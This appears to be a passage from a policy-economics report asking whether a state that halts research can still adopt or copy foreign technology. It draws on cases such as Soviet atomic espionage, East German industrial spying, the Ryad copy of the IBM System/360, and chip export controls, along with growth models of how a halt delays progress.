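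They test this on two rising powers. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's all-big-gun battleship, Dreadnought. China has tried since the 1990s to match the American F-22 stealth fighter but, they argue, had not succeeded by 2018. If the usual view were right, China should have had the easier task, because it had foreign investment, enormous trade and the most extensive cyber-espionage of any country.

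In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, an interview with Gady (2019), the Gillis described what stolen designs can lack. A file may be out of date, or may not explain how to produce a material or fit the parts together. Impurities in a turbine blade, or cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter, can destroy an engine. China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s and had spent over $20 billion on it in the previous decade. The Gillis said its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests, and that its engineers could not work out why.

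Political scientists objected that a state with enough political will can find a way to copy the technology. The Gillis replied that will can't replace experience, which takes years to accumulate. They said that engineers and defence managers mostly agreed with them.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) raised the more damaging objection that states also hinder copying through legal barriers such as export controls and intellectual property law, and that the Gillis say little about the arms trade. If Washington has to forbid the sale of a technology, then complexity alone was probably not enough to protect it. This weakens the comparison between Germany and China, because the two faced different restrictions as well as different machines. The Gillis' own example of Japan supports this objection. In 1905 Japan's navy sailed mostly in British-built warships. The Japanese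 bought foreign ships, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1912–13 they were commissioning battleships faster and larger than Britain's. China can't do the same with the F-22, because nobody will sell it one. Some of China's difficulty must come from this, but two cases are too few to work out how much.

Complexity surely accounts for some of it too. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis replied to the critic Robert Farley that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. They noted that a one-in-a-thousand chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. These are problems of making things reliably, and a country could have them even if it had every drawing.

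Their evidence also stops in 2018. China has since built its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers, and by the end of 2024 onlookers had photographed two newer Chinese combat aircraft in flight. This doesn't prove that China has matched the F-22, but it is more accurate to say that China has not yet done so than that it never will. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* had already attributed the improvement in China's weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it bought and some stolen. On that view, a country that can manufacture gains a lot from theft, which is compatible with the Gillis' claim that the industrial base has to come first.

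A state may also not need to copy a weapon if it can counter it. Gady said that an anti-ship missile costs about $1 million or less, while an American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli agreed that countering a weapon is often much cheaper than matching it, but noted that China was building carriers and fighters anyway, presumably because it didn't think missiles were enough.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

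The Soviet bomb is the most famous case of copying a weapon through espionage, and it partly supports both sides. The United States began a full-scale programme in 1942 and tested a bomb about three years later, in July 1945. The Soviet Union started a small project in 1943, turned it into a crash programme in August 1945 and tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

Soviet scientists avoided much of the work of inventing an atomic bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown that one would work, and the American government published a general account of its methods the same month. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely.

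Even with the stolen intelligence, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium. It had to find uranium, much of it in central Europe, purify graphite, build reactors and build a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel. Its physicists also rechecked the stolen figures, since the intelligence might have been wrong or planted. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved one or two years.

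So the copy took longer than the original, even with excellent intelligence, whereas Mansfield's average imitator needed only 70% of the original time. The Soviet Union was poorer and had just been through a ruinous war, so the comparison isn't a fair test of espionage. But it does count against the Gillis' account of the first half of the twentieth century, which lists Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that could imitate easily. Building an industry was already the slow part of copying in the 1940s. The American monopoly still ended after four years, before the United States had got much lasting use from it.

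### How a state withholds technology

A government can try to keep the knowledge secret, forbid the sale of the product, or deny others the machines needed to make it. Denying machines works best when few firms make them and the know-how to build them hasn't leaked.

From the start of the Cold War until 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The 1982 panel concluded that large amounts of technology were still reaching the bloc. Much of it did no harm, because it had no military use or because others had it too, but a significant part damaged American security. The panel saw no documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a serious loss. The serious losses came more through legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third countries, and the panel warned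 that closing American channels could make third countries more attractive targets.

In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Both firms were from allied countries, and the sales violated export controls. How much the machines helped is disputable, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

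The overall delay that CoCom caused the Soviet Union is also hard to estimate, because the Soviet system created obstacles of its own. The panel observed that Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and that secrecy between departments kept foreign research from reaching them even when Soviet scientists had it.

Since then, technology has become harder to control. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) contrasts the separate, well-defined technologies of the post-war years with modern ones that rest on shared "platforms", such as the internet or genome editing. Firms in many countries build and own these platforms, usually for commercial reasons. A government that restricts only the final product achieves little, because others can use the same platform to make their own. A technology has also often spread by the time officials see that it matters. The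 report concluded that controls have to cover several countries to work.

The American export controls of October 2022 target the inputs needed to develop AI, restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on equipment in 2023. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch government had already kept from China. China can't easily build its own because much of the know-how is unwritten.

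Export controls have had mixed results so far. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre-generation chip that the Chinese firm SMIC had made with older lithography machines. The controls had not stopped China from reaching that generation, but it got there about five years after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which began mass production in 2018. China was already behind before the controls began, so the lag doesn't show how much they slowed it. The controls also gave Chinese chip firms a guaranteed market at home, which may speed up their progress in the long run.

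American policy has changed too often to provide a clean test of whether export controls prevent copying. In 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip designed to comply with the rules, allowed sales again about three months later, and in December said it would permit sales of a stronger chip. A government can change controls on finished chips quickly, but a country without access to chipmaking machines faces a much longer wait before it can make its own.

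### When a leader refuses

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models which states a technological leader will refuse to share with. Two countries divide their resources between arms and consumer goods. If peace holds, each keeps the goods it made. If conflict breaks out, they fight over everything both have made, and each gets a share equal to its share of the arms. If the leader shares its technology, the laggard can produce more arms and more consumer goods. The leader may gain, because there is more to win, or lose, because it faces a better-armed opponent and has to arm more itself.

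Suppose the leader can produce 100 units in all, the laggard can produce 5, and the chance of peace is one half. The laggard then spends everything on arms, because a share of the leader's goods is worth more to it than anything it could make. The leader expects to consume 75.1 units. It would refuse a transfer that raised the laggard's capacity to 50, because its expected consumption would fall to 68.8. Even raising the laggard to 100 would leave the leader slightly worse off, at 75.0. If the laggard instead starts at 30, it already makes consumer goods as well as arms, and the leader expects to consume 66.3 units. Raising the laggard to 50 increases this to 68.8, and raising it to 100 increases it to 75.0, so the leader agrees to the transfer.

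The general result is that leaders refuse to transfer technology more often when the gap is wide, when conflict is likely, and when the laggard can absorb only part of what it receives. Data on patents filed across borders between 1995 and 2018 fit this. Transfers from leaders to laggards fell further below other transfers where there was conflict, measured by sanctions, and where the gap was wide or the laggard had little ability to absorb technology. But patents are an odd proxy for military secrets, because filing one means publishing the invention.

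In theory, if a state halts research while level with its rival, the rival should at first be willing to share its technology because the gap is small. As the gap widens, the rival becomes more likely to refuse, so the state can lose access to foreign technology when it needs it most. But the model probably underestimates how likely near-equals are to refuse each other. The leading state in the model cares only about how much it will consume after one round of peace or conflict, and places no value on staying ahead. The United States plainly does value staying ahead, or it would have less reason to withhold chips from a country as capable as China.

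### Who will sell to a halted state?

A state that has stopped research can avoid most of these costs by buying from an ally at the frontier. Countries such as Norway and Japan fly the F-35 without having to master its engine or software. Commercial technology also moves quickly among friendly countries. According to Mansfield, about 75% of the technologies that American multinationals passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, compared with about 27% in the 1960s. The managers Levin surveyed rated licensing just behind independent research as a way to acquire a competitor's technology, but the competitor has to be willing to sell. Buying also leaves the state dependent on its supplier for parts and upgrades, though that may be tolerable with an ally.

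If the rival alone is at the frontier, the state has to rely on whatever the rival exports or publishes, and on theft. An article in China-US Focus proposed that the United States let China lead in some expensive fields, such as missiles or sonar, and then imitate Chinese hardware with the help of sophisticated intelligence operations. The United States has the industrial base that the Gillis think a copier needs, but it would have to keep that base in use, because experience of building such weapons fades quickly without practice.

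Even a good copier saves less than the proposal implies. At Mansfield's average, copying every Chinese advance would cost the United States 65% of what China spent to develop it, assuming similar prices, and the copies would still arrive late. The Gillis' argument implies that copying a weapon as complex as a stealth fighter would save almost nothing.

A government considering a halt can check in advance which other countries are near the frontier, whether they are friendly, and whether the technology can be copied from a sample, like a microbe, or depends on manufacturing know-how, like a jet engine. The halt is riskiest when the only likely leader is a rival and the technology depends mainly on a process inside that rival's factories.

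## Can a state that has stopped research still use what others invent?

A state needs domestic experts to copy a foreign invention, or even to choose which one to buy. Many of those experts are researchers, so the most serious objection to relying on adoption is that research is also how a state learns to adopt. The simple adoption model leaves this out by assuming that a halt sets a state's own research to zero without changing its adoption rate, δ. If research keeps δ high, a halt lowers δ as well.

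### Absorptive capacity

The idea comes from work on firms. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms do research partly to invent and partly to learn from competitors and universities, and they called the ability to learn this way absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they described it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use.

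A firm's ability to use what others invent depends mostly on what its people already know about related subjects. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood the concepts. Firms acquire such knowledge mainly as a by-product of doing research, but also by manufacturing and by sending staff for advanced training.

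Absorptive capacity is cumulative, because what a firm learns this year makes it easier to learn more next year and to judge which early results will matter. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may therefore never be able to use new knowledge in that field, however valuable. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. The firm misses signs that it should invest again, and if it does notice them, it has to spend more to catch up than it would have spent to continue. Cohen and Levinthal also quote Robert Reich's worry that Monsanto's exit from one type of silicon manufacturing might be irreversible, since each generation of the technology builds on the one before.

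A state that halts research because it fears a technology will probably keep watching the field, so it is less likely than a firm to miss signs of new developments. But its cost of re-entering the field will rise just as a firm's does.

Doing research helps most with learning from others when a field moves fast, builds heavily on its own earlier findings, or relies on knowledge that nobody has written down. If anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, doing research makes no difference to the ability to absorb it.

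Cohen and Levinthal tested their account on 1,719 business units of American manufacturing firms, using the survey of research managers that also supplied the estimates of copying costs. They reasoned that if research helps firms learn, firms should spend more on it when useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. Basic science should be harder to absorb than applied science, because nobody produces it with a particular firm's needs in mind. As they predicted, business units spent more on research, relative to sales, where managers rated basic science as more relevant, and the same was not true of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms seemed to spend more where knowledge leaked more easily, although economists usually expect leaks to discourage research.

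This shows that firms spend money as if research helped them learn. It doesn't show what happens to a firm that stops doing research, and Cohen and Levinthal don't test lockout. Their argument does imply that a halt gets harder to sustain as a rival discovers more, because the state would gain more from having researchers who could understand those discoveries.

### How much catch-up depends on research

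Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, looked for the effect in national statistics. They compared the same industries across twelve OECD countries and asked whether an industry that was behind the leading country caught up faster if it did more research. In simplified form, they estimated an equation like this one:

productivity growth = ρr + (δ₀ + δ₁r)G

Here r is the industry's research spending as a share of its output, and G is its productivity gap with the leading country. The term ρr is growth from the industry's own inventions, δ₀ is the rate of catch-up without research, and δ₁r is what research adds to that rate. They found that research had a statistically and economically significant effect on both invention and catch-up. Education also played a major role, and trade only a small one.

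If research r drops to zero, the industry stops producing its own inventions and loses the part of catch-up that depended on research, but it keeps δ₀G, the part that did not. The loss of catch-up is proportional to the gap G, so it is slight for a state near the frontier and grows as the state falls behind.

When Southland draws level with Northland, Southland is adding five litres a year and Northland adopts at 50% a year. Suppose only ten of those 50 percentage points would survive without microbe research, and the other 40 halve every three and a half years as specialists retire or change field. After three years, Northland is nine litres behind, compared with eight if its adoption rate had held steady, so the government would see almost nothing wrong at first. After ten years, it is 22 litres behind instead of ten. In the long run, the gap approaches 50 litres, or ten years of Southland's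 progress, instead of ten litres, or two years.

The ten points are invented, and the OECD estimates can't supply a real figure because they describe whole industries, where research rises and falls but rarely stops. If the halted field accounts for 5% of an industry's research, the industry's r barely changes and the equation predicts only slightly slower catch-up, even though the field itself has lost all its researchers. For that field, the prediction is too optimistic if its knowledge is specialised, and about right if neighbouring fields teach most of the same skills. The equation also ties catch-up to research spending at the time, which implies that the ability to adopt returns as soon as funding does, whereas it returns slowly if Cohen and Levinthal are right.

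### Stolen technology in East Germany

East Germany relied unusually heavily on foreign technology, and its secret police, the Stasi, kept a record of what they stole. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used that record to measure how much the theft helped between 1970 and 1989. The record lists 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants, and they used keywords on each entry to assign most of the information to 16 industrial sectors. They then checked whether a sector's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed in the three years after it received more information, controlling for patenting and the initial size of the gap.

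The productivity gap did narrow. Without espionage, they estimate, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their 2017 working paper of the same title implied about 6%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method of calculation. In the working paper's data, West German productivity was still almost three times East Germany's in 1989.

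East Germany's electronics and computer sector received by far the most stolen information. West German productivity in that sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and the working paper estimates that it would have reached 6.6 times without the spying. So even a very large flow of secrets only slowed East Germany's relative decline in a fast-moving field.

Espionage worked best where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, the estimated effect was about twelve times as large as in the quarter with the widest, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson take this as a sign that engineers need absorptive capacity before they can use stolen knowledge. If they are right, a state that halts while in the lead starts with the best conditions for copying and gradually loses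 them. (They note that ordinary research shows the opposite pattern, with higher returns further from the frontier. The two results are compatible if research builds the skills that stolen documents presuppose.)

In sectors that received more stolen information, East German firms later filed fewer patents relative to output, while patenting in West Germany didn't change. Glitz and Meyersson conclude that spying displaced domestic research. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because copied inventions aren't new and shouldn't receive patents. But the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi files. She judged the programme a failure in the end, because East Germany poured resources into stealing technology instead of generating it, and because the secrecy of spying conflicted with the openness that science needs. In an article that OODA Loop reposted, she said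 the programme had early successes but stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, when East Germany tried to make a one-megabit memory chip. In the same article, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for leading the world. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) adds that Soviet acquisitions often ended in technical dead ends.

East Germany never stopped its own research, so it had engineers ready to use what its spies sent. A state that stopped all research would have fewer. But East Germany was a badly run planned economy under a Western embargo, and a rich, open state might get more from the same documents.

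### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In the mid-1960s, Soviet institutes were designing their own computers, most of which could not run each other's programs. The best of them, the BESM-6, was close to the Western state of the art but not beyond it, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing. IBM had meanwhile launched the System/360, a family of large and small machines that all ran the same software. The Soviet answer, called Ryad, dates from 1967, according to a CIA report. Five Soviet-bloc countries joined in 1969, and Moscow apparently made its final decision to follow IBM that year.

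V. K. Levin, the computer designer who led the pilot project, gives the reasons for copying IBM's design in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write operating systems and the other basic software that users needed. A machine that reproduced IBM's design exactly could run IBM's software. The government also considered buying licences from the British firm ICL or from Siemens, but the foreign currency was never provided. IBM's manuals were also more complete, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them.

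The Soviet bloc gained a large body of working software, a common standard and a design suited to mass production. It built more than 15,000 of the machines over about thirty years, though planners had hoped to have 35,000 running by 1980. The bloc still lagged behind IBM, which had begun to replace the System/360 with the System/370 before the first Ryads appeared in the early 1970s. A forum post titled *RYAD*, which is weak evidence, describes the copies as unreliable, seldom fully compatible, and years behind IBM in features such as virtual memory.

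Whether the decision made the lag worse is still disputed. According to the forum post, it was a tremendous blow to Soviet designers, who had to catch up with advancing technology using inferior components. Boris Malinovsky's 1994 popular history drew attention to a bitter quarrel over whether to copy IBM or ICL. Levin, who was defending his own project, replies that the machines were so alike that the choice hardly mattered, and that the later decline of the European firms proved IBM the right model. In *How IBM Won* (2025), Bodrova and Kalinov use declassified archives to show that Soviet leaders had accepted by 1967 that their earlier measures had failed and that the gap was still growing. They blame ministries that looked after their own interests and leaders who didn't see how important the industry was, and they report that the government ignored other options proposed by leading scientists.

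The archives show that the lag came before the copying, so copying can't have been its original cause. But it's impossible to tell from them whether one of those other options would have done better.

The Soviet Union could copy the System/360 because it had done its own research and had trained people who could learn what they didn't yet know. According to Levin, the two specialists who worked out how the machine was put together had earlier helped to design a Soviet computer, the Vesna. Even with them, the team lacked some of the skills it needed. In the second part of his essay, Levin calls the hiring of many young programmers from two Moscow universities the decisive factor in adopting IBM's software.

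### Money and organisation

A military may understand a new weapon perfectly and still fail to adopt it. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that a state needs the money to buy or build an innovation and armed forces that can change their recruiting, training or operations to use it. A state that lacks either can instead counter the innovation, form alliances or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's dissertation of the same name.

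Aircraft carriers require both money and organisational change. A navy has to pay for the ship, its aircraft and its escorts. It also has to train crews to launch and land aircraft in quick succession on a moving deck, and to give aviators authority that gunnery officers used to hold. According to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book, the Soviet navy had money and naval experts but never built a carrier comparable to the American ones, partly because of the organisational demands of a dominant navy. Carriers had been in public view for decades, so the Soviet navy already knew about the invention.

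On this theory, a research halt does limited damage to a state's ability to adopt new weapons, as long as its armed forces are still free to buy foreign ones and practise with them. The state keeps its money, and its officers go on learning. A rival that invents a weapon first must also reorganise its forces to use it, which gives other states time to catch up. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies had both overtaken it in using them. If the halt forbids use as well as research, the forces get no practice, and the state may need many years to reorganise them after it buys the weapon.

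### What a halt can leave running

A state can keep monitoring the field through foreign journals, purchased samples and intelligence. That should show it how far behind it is and so prevent the blindness that Cohen and Levinthal describe. But monitoring is a poor way to preserve the ability to adopt the technology. They argue that a few "gatekeepers" who follow outside developments are not enough if the rest of the organisation lacks the background to use what they pass on, especially when the technology is changing quickly. Of the items the Stasi's evaluators graded, they marked only 2.8% as very valuable, and those few accounted for the largest gains. To benefit from them, East Germany needed people who could identify them and factories that could use them.

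There is better evidence that work in neighbouring fields helps a state use what others invent. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that firms pay for basic research partly to become a "fast second" when a competitor makes an advance, and the importance of education in the OECD results also supports this. If Northland kept its vaccine makers and brewers at work, it would still have people who know how to grow microbes in tanks. But Cohen and Levinthal also say that some of a firm's knowledge has to be very close to what it wants to learn. A brewer may not know why Southland's strain can survive in fuel that kills other microbes.

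Defensive research would come closer to preserving the ability to adopt what others invent. To learn how to detect and kill escaped microbes, Northland's biologists would have to grow Southland's strains and find out how they work. None of these studies measures the effect of defensive research, so the case for it is inferred from the value of closely related knowledge. But the better defensive research preserves the ability to adopt, the harder it is to distinguish from the research that the state has stopped.

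Keeping trained staff employed is less useful if they have nothing to practise on. Hiring them back later is also slow. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that new technical staff take a long time to become effective, particularly in developing products and processes. Staff can stay in practice by running the technology or by training with an ally. Manufacturing experience also builds absorptive capacity, so a halt that leaves existing tanks in operation and permits imports should preserve much more of that capacity than one that closes the industry. The Ryad project suggests that good graduates can fill many of the gaps if some experienced designers remain to lead them.

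None of this work measures how quickly the ability to adopt fades once research stops. A government that allows adoption could track this by timing each year how long its staff take to get a recent foreign version working. If that time keeps growing, its adoption rate is falling, and the government can see this well before the gap in performance becomes obvious.

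## Does adopting foreign inventions defeat the purpose of the halt?

A state that can still adopt foreign inventions will probably end up using the technology it stopped developing. Whether the halt has then failed, as the adopt-or-fall-behind dilemma implies, depends on the government's aim. It may have wanted to delay the technology everywhere, to delay it at home, or to avoid taking part in making it, and adoption affects each aim differently.

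Northland's halt delayed the 130-litre strain by seven years. If Northland adopts the strain two years later, the delay at home is nine years. Copying the strain doesn't undo the seven-year delay, because Southland has already developed it by then. Northland does give up the chance to keep its own tanks free of the strain for good.

The seven years depend on Northland having been the faster state. If Southland had been ahead all along and had learned nothing from Northland, the halt would have delayed each new strain by two years in Northland and not at all elsewhere. Even a short delay at home can be useful, because if Southland's tanks leak in their first year, Northland finds out before it fills its own. But this helps only if the harm stays in one country, and a microbe that ruins harvests may spread to others.

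Whether adopting a foreign strain defeats the purpose of the halt depends on what the government objects to. If it objects to the danger of the experiments, the halt ends that danger at home, even if Northland later uses a finished foreign strain. If it thinks helping to create such microbes is wrong, it can consistently copy a finished strain but not buy one, because the payment would help fund the next. If it objects to any use of the microbe, it also needs to ban adoption.

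### How much one state's halt slows the world

Suppose the world's rate of progress in a technology is proportional to R^λ, where R is the total research effort of all states and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If a state that supplies 30% of the effort stops, R falls to 70% of its old value. If λ is 1, the rate of progress also falls to 70%, so progress that used to take ten years takes 14.3. If λ is 0.5, the rate falls only to 84%, and the same progress takes 12 years.

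| Halted state's share of world research | Pace if λ = 1 | Pace if λ = 0.75 | Pace if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 45% |

λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, since losing one of two teams on the same problem costs little. There is no agreed value. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use 1 as their benchmark and 0.75 as a check, and they mention a suggestion that λ could even exceed 1 because researchers help each other. Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of AI corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

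λ can also fall below 1 because the best researchers get hired first, so each expansion brings in weaker ones. A budget cut might remove the weakest researchers, but a halt removes the best ones too, so a λ estimated from periods of expansion may understate how much a halt slows progress.

### Whether the slowdown lasts

At 70% of the old pace, the world loses another 0.3 years every year, so the delay grows for as long as the halt lasts. The economist Charles Jones proposed a type of model in 1995, now called semi-endogenous growth, in which the delay eventually stops growing. In these models, research gets harder as technology advances:

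growth rate of A = αS^λ/A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Steady growth requires ever more research effort. When one state stops, growth drops at once, but because technology then advances more slowly, the remaining researchers face easier problems than they otherwise would have. If their number keeps growing as fast as before, the growth rate gradually returns to normal, though the level of technology stays permanently below what it would have been.

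Bloom and colleagues estimated β from American data. For the whole economy, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, fell by about 5% a year, which gives a β of 3.4. For computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, so β is only 0.2. Doubling chip density still took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, because chips had already improved so much.

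With these figures and a λ of 1, a permanent 30% cut in effort would leave the level of technology in the whole economy about 10% lower than it would have been. Chip density would be 83% lower. The two losses look very different but are similar in years, because chips improve so fast:

| Years since the halt | Delay if research never gets harder | Delay, whole economy | Delay, computer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
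| 10 | 3 years | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 6 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 50 | 15 years | 6.3 years | 4.9 years |
| Long run | no limit | 7 years | 5 years |

In the first decade, all three columns are close, so the simple arithmetic is good enough for a short halt. The long-run delay is the time the remaining researchers take to grow to the original total. At growth of about 5% a year, replacing a missing 30% takes seven years and replacing 80% takes about 32. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, replacing 30% would take 36 years.

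The same rule gives a very short delay for a field whose research effort is growing very fast. Gan assumes that compute for AI doubles every six months. If research needed only compute, the rest of the world would replace a missing 30% in about three months and a missing 80% in about 14 months. In such a field, the reduction in total effort from a halt delays progress only briefly, unless the state also slows the growth of effort elsewhere.

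This calculation treats all researchers as if they worked at the frontier. If the halted state is ahead of everyone else, the others must reach the point where it stopped before they can advance the frontier. The estimate should therefore also include the catch-up times worked out earlier.

### Main sources and minor ones

Most countries get nearly all their new technology from abroad. In *International Technology Diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) estimated how much, using data on research, productivity and patents, which show where inventors expect their ideas to be useful. They attributed 87% of French productivity growth to foreign research. They also estimated that the United States and Japan together accounted for at least two thirds of the growth in every country in the study, and that foreign research was about two thirds as potent as domestic research.

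Even the United States, the largest source of inventions, relied heavily on other countries. In *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, an earlier version of the work, Eaton and Kortum (1994) attributed about half of American productivity growth to foreign technology.

Keller (2004), in a survey also called *International Technology Diffusion*, puts the foreign share at 90% or more for most countries. In 1995, the seven largest industrial economies accounted for about 84% of the world's research and development and 64% of its production.

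Suppose a country gets 90% of its growth from abroad and stops research in every field. If it can still adopt foreign inventions as well as before, it loses at most a tenth of its growth at first, and growth elsewhere barely changes. But if the United States and Japan had both stopped, growth in France would at first have fallen to a third or less of its previous rate, assuming a λ of 1 and that no other country reacted. So adoption works best for a state whose halt delays almost nothing abroad. A state that is a main source of inventions can delay a technology everywhere by halting, but it then has fewer foreign inventions to adopt.

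A state's share of research is only a rough guide to how much other states depend on it, because its inventions may not spread abroad. Keller sees no sign of a single pool of technology open to every country. In Eaton and Kortum's model, as he presents it, a country matters more for world growth if its inventions spread quickly. If the world's stock of technologies grows by 5% a year, a unit of research has a weight of 0.91 when inventions take an average of two years to reach other countries, and 0.5 when they take twenty. Because secret inventions spread more slowly, halting secret research slows other states less than halting an equal amount of open research.

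These percentages are less reliable than they look. Keller warns that models of this type need strong assumptions, such as a particular statistical distribution for the quality of new technologies, and that researchers often take some of the numbers from earlier studies. The results are therefore partly simulated, and readers can't easily tell what drives them. He also notes that a simpler method, applied to similar data, found no significant effect of technology stocks on productivity. The estimates date from before China became a main center of research, so they can't show what an American halt would do today. They also cover whole economies, and one country may dominate a single technology while doing little research in others.

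### When the followers rely on one leader

In *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017) make the strongest theoretical case that a leader's halt slows everyone. They ask why the United States tolerates more inequality than Scandinavia does. In their model, entrepreneurs work hard at inventing only if success pays much better than failure. A country with "cutthroat" rewards invents more, while one with "cuddly" rewards gives its entrepreneurs better insurance against failure. Only the leader advances the technological frontier, and the other countries build on its inventions.

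A follower that chooses cuddly rewards becomes poorer relative to the leader but eventually grows as fast, because the leader keeps supplying new technology. Its people may even be better off than the leader's. The same choice by the leader would do more harm, because growth would slow everywhere, including at home. In the calibration, American growth would fall from 2.1% a year to about 1.7%, and every other country's growth would fall to the same rate in the long run.

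That slowdown is mild because easing off in this model is far from stopping. Entrepreneurs succeed 7.6% of the time under cuddly rewards, compared with 9% under cutthroat rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues do not model a halt, but their equation for technology gives a rough idea of its effects. With their estimates, a follower with cuddly rewards settles at about 68% of the leader's level. If the leader then stopped all research and this follower immediately switched to cutthroat rewards, the follower would take about 17 years to catch up, and the frontier would not move until then. A follower that started at 95% would take between two and three years. Once the follower caught up, the frontier would grow at its old rate again.

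The calibration doesn't test the theory, because Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that all 20 rich countries in it had chosen cuddly rewards. They then estimated the difference between the two kinds of country from those 20 countries' incomes relative to the United States between 1970 and 2005. In the model, only financial rewards drive invention, which is also a poor description of a government weapons laboratory.

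Their evidence from medicines is more direct. The United States has let drug prices rise while other rich countries control them, and American firms spent 21.8% of their sales on research in 2006, compared with 10.4% for German firms and 8.7% for French ones. American firms and research bodies held the patents on most of the 252 new drugs that American regulators approved between 1998 and 2007. But British firms spent a larger share of their sales on research than American ones, 23.1%, despite Britain's price controls. Many of these firms also sell worldwide, so a firm's location doesn't show which countries' customers paid for its research.

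### Rivals may do more research

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that other states keep their research effort unchanged. If the state that halts had supplied 30% of the total effort, the others could cancel the slowdown by expanding their own research by 43%. If it had supplied 80%, they would have to expand fivefold, which would take a long time in fields where researchers take long to train. The possibility that rivals will expand their research is therefore a stronger objection to a halt by one of several similar states than to a halt by a dominant one.

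In one case of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, one country's reaction completely offsets the slowdown in another. Two countries start level, and a social democratic party in one of them forbids very unequal rewards. The other country then adopts them and takes the lead, so the technological frontier grows as fast as it would have with either country in front. The party's country ends up better off than its rival because it gets the inventions and keeps its insurance. A research halt could bind a government in much the same way. But "better off" in this model refers to consumption and leisure, and doesn't include the loss of power to a rival.

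Such a switch is more likely the closer the followers are to the leader. In the model, with the same calibration, the original leader is guaranteed to stay in front only if every follower starts below 60% of its level. A government with a much closer rival can't assume that the frontier will stay where it is during a halt.

All this is theory, since Acemoglu and colleagues don't observe a country increasing its research because another has stopped. Other countries could also respond by slowing their own research. Arbel and Tokson observe that competitors often speed up when an AI leader does, which suggests that the reverse might also hold. A rival that invests mainly out of fear of falling behind has less reason to hurry once the leader stops, though one that wants to lead has a new opportunity to do so.

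### Researchers and firms may leave

A state's halt doesn't stop its researchers from working abroad. If the state supplied 30% of world effort, and a third of its researchers emigrated and stayed as productive as before, world effort would fall to 80% of its previous level. Without emigration it would fall to 70%, so with a λ of 1, emigration makes the slowdown a third smaller. If all the researchers emigrated, the halt would cause no delay in the long run.

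Researchers who emigrate also take tacit know-how with them, which, as Keller notes, people pass on most effectively face to face. The effort figures therefore understate the harm of emigration to the halted state, because its rival gets experienced researchers who can teach others.

After the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities in 1933, many of them continued their work in Britain and the United States. Hans Bethe, one of the physicists who lost a post, later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. This shows that a country can lose many researchers to its enemies, but it's a poor guide to how many would leave under a halt, because those scientists were fleeing persecution. A biologist who can no longer work on fuel microbes can stay in Northland and work on vaccines.

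Firms can relocate research without losing their customers. Keller cites David Teece's estimate that transferring technology within a multinational firm accounted for almost 20% of a project's total cost on average, and 36% for machinery. A firm that expects large profits would still pay this. A government could also forbid its firms to do the research in their foreign subsidiaries, but this would be harder to enforce than a halt at home.

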